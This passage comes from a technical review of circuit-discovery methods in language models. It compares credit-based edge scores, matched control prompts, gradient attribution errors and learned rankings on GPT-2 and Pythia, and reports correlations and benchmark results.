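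The test covered five components from each layer except the last, plus the embedding. The correlations below are Spearman correlations between score and damage, calculated within each layer and then averaged. Components in the same layer have the same receivers, so this is a stricter test than comparing components from different layers.

| Model | Components tested | Cut off from attention | Cut off from MLPs |
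|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The scores are a good guide to which components matter for predicting general text. In the largest model, both the scores and the damage from ablation ranged over four to five orders of magnitude. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attention results are noisier because a change in attention scores affects the output less directly.

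This test is easier than one on a random sample, because the researchers chose the five components in each layer to cover the range of scores, and widely spaced scores are easier to rank. The test also used sums, so it doesn't show that any single edge is accurate. A component with strong edges to the wrong heads could still have the right total.

The check also lacked a simpler score for comparison. The same vector $c_k$ appears in the score and in the ablation, so a component that writes long vectors will tend to have a high score and cause a lot of damage when ablated. The length of $c_k$ alone, or the norm of the component's virtual weights, might predict the damage nearly as well. Without those comparisons, the high correlations are not evidence that interaction-based edges are better than weight-magnitude edges.

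### Known connections in a name-completion task

Chen and colleagues tested more specific connections on the GPT-2 Small circuit that Li and colleagues used as a reference. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should predict "Alice", the name that occurs only once. The researchers who discovered the circuit used path patching, which replaces the message along one connection with the message from an altered prompt. They found three connections:

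- S-inhibition heads, which suppress the repeated name, affect the queries of name mover heads, which copy a name to the output.
- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads, which detect the repetition, affect the values of S-inhibition heads.
- Previous-token heads affect the keys of induction heads.

Chen and colleagues look for these connections without altering the prompt by passing "credit" backwards from a receiving head. They first divide the head's credit among the positions it attends to, according to how much each contributed to the head's output. They then divide each position's credit equally among keys, queries and values, and divide each of those shares among the components that contributed to that key, query or value.

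A component's share is its contribution $r_i$ divided by the sum of all contributions. Shares become unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 10 and −9 add up to 1, so their shares would be 10 and −9. The method prevents this by keeping the size of the denominator at or above 80 percent of the sum of the contributions' absolute values. In this example the minimum is 15.2, so the shares become about 0.66 and −0.59.

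The method found all three connections in 100 prompts. Among heads outside the first layer, the best-placed S-inhibition head had a median rank of 1 for the name movers' queries but 10 for their keys. For the values of S-inhibition heads, the median ranks were 1 for duplicate-token heads and 2 for induction heads. Previous-token heads had a median rank of 3 for the keys of induction heads. Credit can therefore identify the same connections as an intervention and distinguish whether they run through queries, keys or values.

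### Constant credit and matched controls

These ranks exclude heads in layer 0, the first layer. When those heads are included, the S-inhibition heads fall from rank 1 to 3, the induction heads from 2 to 5 and the previous-token heads from 3 to 7. The duplicate-token heads stay at rank 1, but only because two of them are in layer 0 and receive high credit on every prompt.

Chen and colleagues established this by comparing each prompt with a matched control that has no repeated name to suppress, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Carol gave a drink to". The table gives the share of credit that several heads received on each kind of prompt, with keys, queries and values combined.

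| Receiving heads | Source head | Known role of source | Task prompts | Control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | 1.46% | 0.60% |
| Name movers | Layer 0, head 8 | none | 13.26% | 13.61% |
| S-inhibition | Layer 3, head 0 | duplicate token | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| S-inhibition | Layer 5, head 5 | induction | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| S-inhibition | Layer 0, head 11 | none | 13.86% | 14.40% |
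| Induction | Layer 4, head 11 | previous token | 2.92% | 0.46% |
| Induction | Layer 0, head 1 | duplicate token | 13.12% | 10.27% |

On the task prompts alone, the layer-0 heads look several times as important as the heads that perform the task. Telling the two groups apart requires the control prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer-0 components act like a bias term, a constant the model adds regardless of the input.

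The separation is not perfect. One layer-1 head with no known role lost 38 percent of its credit from the name movers on the control prompts, and another more than doubled its credit from the induction heads. Chen and colleagues also had no controls for a second task, in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They looked for four groups of known connections, and the best member of each group had a median rank between 2 and 3.5 when layer-0 components were excluded, but between 4 and 10 when they were included. Without controls, they could not test which of the high-ranking edges were specific to the task.

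### Contribution and causal effect

A component's contribution is how much it added to the computation that took place. Its causal effect is how much the output would change if something else replaced that contribution, so the effect depends on the replacement. Suppose one component adds 5 on both the task prompt and the control prompt, while another adds 2 on the task prompt and 0 on the control prompt. If we replace each contribution on the task prompt with its value on the control prompt, the first component has no effect and the second has an effect of 2. If we set each contribution to zero instead, the effects are 5 and 2.

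A component can be necessary even if its output is constant across prompts. Path patching doesn't detect such a component because its output is the same on the altered prompt, but setting it to zero might ruin the task along with everything else the model does. In the Pythia test, cutting the embedding off from the MLPs raised perplexity by more than 1,000 in every model.

Contributions that count only direct effects on the output can also be too low for early components. *reward-lens* (2026) examined reward models, which score other models' responses during training. In one comparison of two responses, the last three MLPs had the largest direct contributions, but replacing their outputs had almost no effect. Replacing the outputs of the first two MLPs and the first attention layer had the largest effects. Early layers can affect the score through all the later layers, and direct contributions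 don't include these indirect effects.

Ablation can also miss heads that contribute to the answer. In *MURANO* (2026), each of the three main name mover heads had a clear effect when the researchers replaced its output with the output from an altered prompt. But replacing all three outputs with their averages barely changed the model's preference for the correct name, from 3.484 to 3.520 logits. Other heads may have compensated, since the known circuit includes backup name movers. A cluster of these three heads would fail a test of necessity even though all three contribute to the answer.

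### Graphs averaged over general text

The constant edges are a serious problem for clustering. Suppose four units form two pairs, each joined by an edge of 2 that matters for one task, and a fifth unit is connected to all four by edges of 13. These strengths are similar to the credit shares above. Separating one pair from the rest gives an n-cut of 1.18, but splitting off a single paired unit gives a lower n-cut of 1.15, so the best division into two clusters breaks up one of the pairs. Without the constant edges, the two pairs would be disconnected from each other.

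A graph averaged over general text could therefore group units that exchange a lot of signal on any text, rather than units that support the same capability. The high correlations in the Pythia test do not rule this out, because perplexity on general text also depends heavily on components that every task uses.

Subtracting the edges measured on control prompts would help, but someone has to choose a task and write the controls first. Another option would be to score each edge by its standard deviation across inputs instead of its average or root mean square. This would remove constant edges without any controls, but it would keep edges that vary for reasons unrelated to a capability, such as the length of the text.

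*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* provides evidence that the problem affects real circuits. The study used integrated gradients to find the most important tenth of the heads and MLP layers for each prompt, in six tasks and five models. A task's circuit consisted of the components that were in the top tenth for at least half of its prompts. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did.

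These attributions already used altered prompts, which should have removed components that do exactly the same thing on the original and altered prompts. The circuits still overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. A whole MLP layer probably does something different for each task, so contrasting prompts cannot separate the tasks when the unit is that large.

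Circuits made of smaller units were more specific to their task. With single MLP neurons as the units, a task's own circuit mattered 29.4 points more than other tasks' circuits. However, the neurons that recurred across a task's prompts made up only about 4 percent of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 89 percent for heads and MLP layers. Averaging over prompts would therefore weaken many of the neuron edges that distinguish one task from another.

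The choice of attribution method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits of heads and MLP layers that shared 23 percent of their combined units. Circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56 percent of theirs on average.

### Errors in gradient-based scores

Some of this disagreement may come from errors in the gradients. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates with the actual effect of replacing each component. If $M(a)$ is the output measure as a function of the component's activation $a$, and $\delta$ is the change in that activation, then

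$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

The first term on the right is the gradient estimate. The second term, which involves the matrix of second derivatives $H$, is usually the main source of error. Most of this curvature comes from later parts of the network, so correcting for the component's own nonlinearity does not help.

For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. Integrated gradients reduced this error from 18 to 3 percent for the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, but only from 69 to 64 percent for factual recall in Pythia-410M.

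Such errors can remove a unit from a circuit. Head 11 in layer 4, the previous-token head in the table above, had the seventh-largest true effect in GPT-2 Small but ranked 27th by gradient. Adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th.

Even accurate effects for single components would not be enough to choose a group. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that such effects do not guarantee that a circuit works when one intervenes on all its parts together.

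### Integrated gradients and learned masks

The learned rankings of Arora and colleagues take joint effects into account, because training repeatedly replaces many units at once. Besides the toy network described earlier, they tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of model and task. The benchmark keeps the $k$ highest-ranked units or edges and gives the others their values from an altered prompt. It then measures $L_k$, the logit of the correct answer minus that of the altered prompt's answer. Faithfulness is

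$$F(k) = \frac{L_k - L_0}{L_{\text{all}} - L_0},$$

which is 0 when nothing is kept and 1 for the full model. The main metric, CPR, is the area under $F$ as the share of units or edges kept rises from almost nothing to everything. A random ranking scores about 0.25.

CPR can exceed 1 because some units make the correct answer less likely. If the correct answer leads by 2 logits in the full model, and removing those units raises the lead to 6, then $F$ is 3 (taking $L_0$ as 0). CPR also depends mostly on large circuits, since half the area comes from circuits that keep more than half of the units.

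Arora and colleagues therefore added a second metric, compactness. It measures how often the pruned model still prefers the correct answer and gives much more weight to small circuits. The averages on the benchmark's validation data were as follows:

| Metric | Integrated gradients | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CPR, heads and MLP layers | 1.30 | 2.06 |
| CPR, edges | 1.61 | 6.59 |
| Compactness, heads and MLP layers | 0.47 | 0.48 |
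| Compactness, edges | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The learned method also led the benchmark's public ranking, which uses secret test data, scoring 5.6 to the next entry's 1.95. But its advantage is almost entirely in CPR. Integrated gradients were about as good at finding a small set of heads and MLP layers that preserves the answer, and better at finding a small set of edges that does so. Integrated gradients were much worse at identifying the parts of the model that work against the answer.

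The learned method also has an advantage on CPR because it is trained to maximize the same logit difference, with sizes $k$ drawn evenly from the whole range, which is close to optimizing the metric directly. When Arora and colleagues drew small sizes more often, compactness for edges rose to about 0.92 and CPR fell slightly, to 6.29.

A CPR of 6.59 means that the pruned networks favored the correct answer several times as strongly as the full model did. Their graphs do not necessarily describe the model better, because the full model includes edges that oppose the correct answer, and a graph of its computation should include them too.

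Arora and colleagues prove that after the first step of a simple version of the training, the expected scores approximate integrated gradients, with more weight on the middle of the path and the average over all units subtracted. A version without the learning scored 1.33 on heads and MLP layers, about the same as integrated gradients. The improvement comes from later training steps, which measure each unit's effect while the current ranking determines how strongly the other units are replaced.

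Better estimates of each unit's individual effect would probably not close the gap. Arora and colleagues also ranked heads and MLP layers by replacing them one at a time, and the better of two versions had an average CPR of about 1.15, below integrated gradients. The main weakness of gradient-based scores on this metric therefore seems to be that they rate each unit separately, as exact ablation of single units also does.

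Learned rankings cannot yet be used to build a graph for clustering. Each one requires pairs of prompts for a task chosen in advance, and it ranks edges by their importance to that task. One could learn rankings for many tasks and group the edges that rank highly on the same tasks, but Arora and colleagues did not try this.
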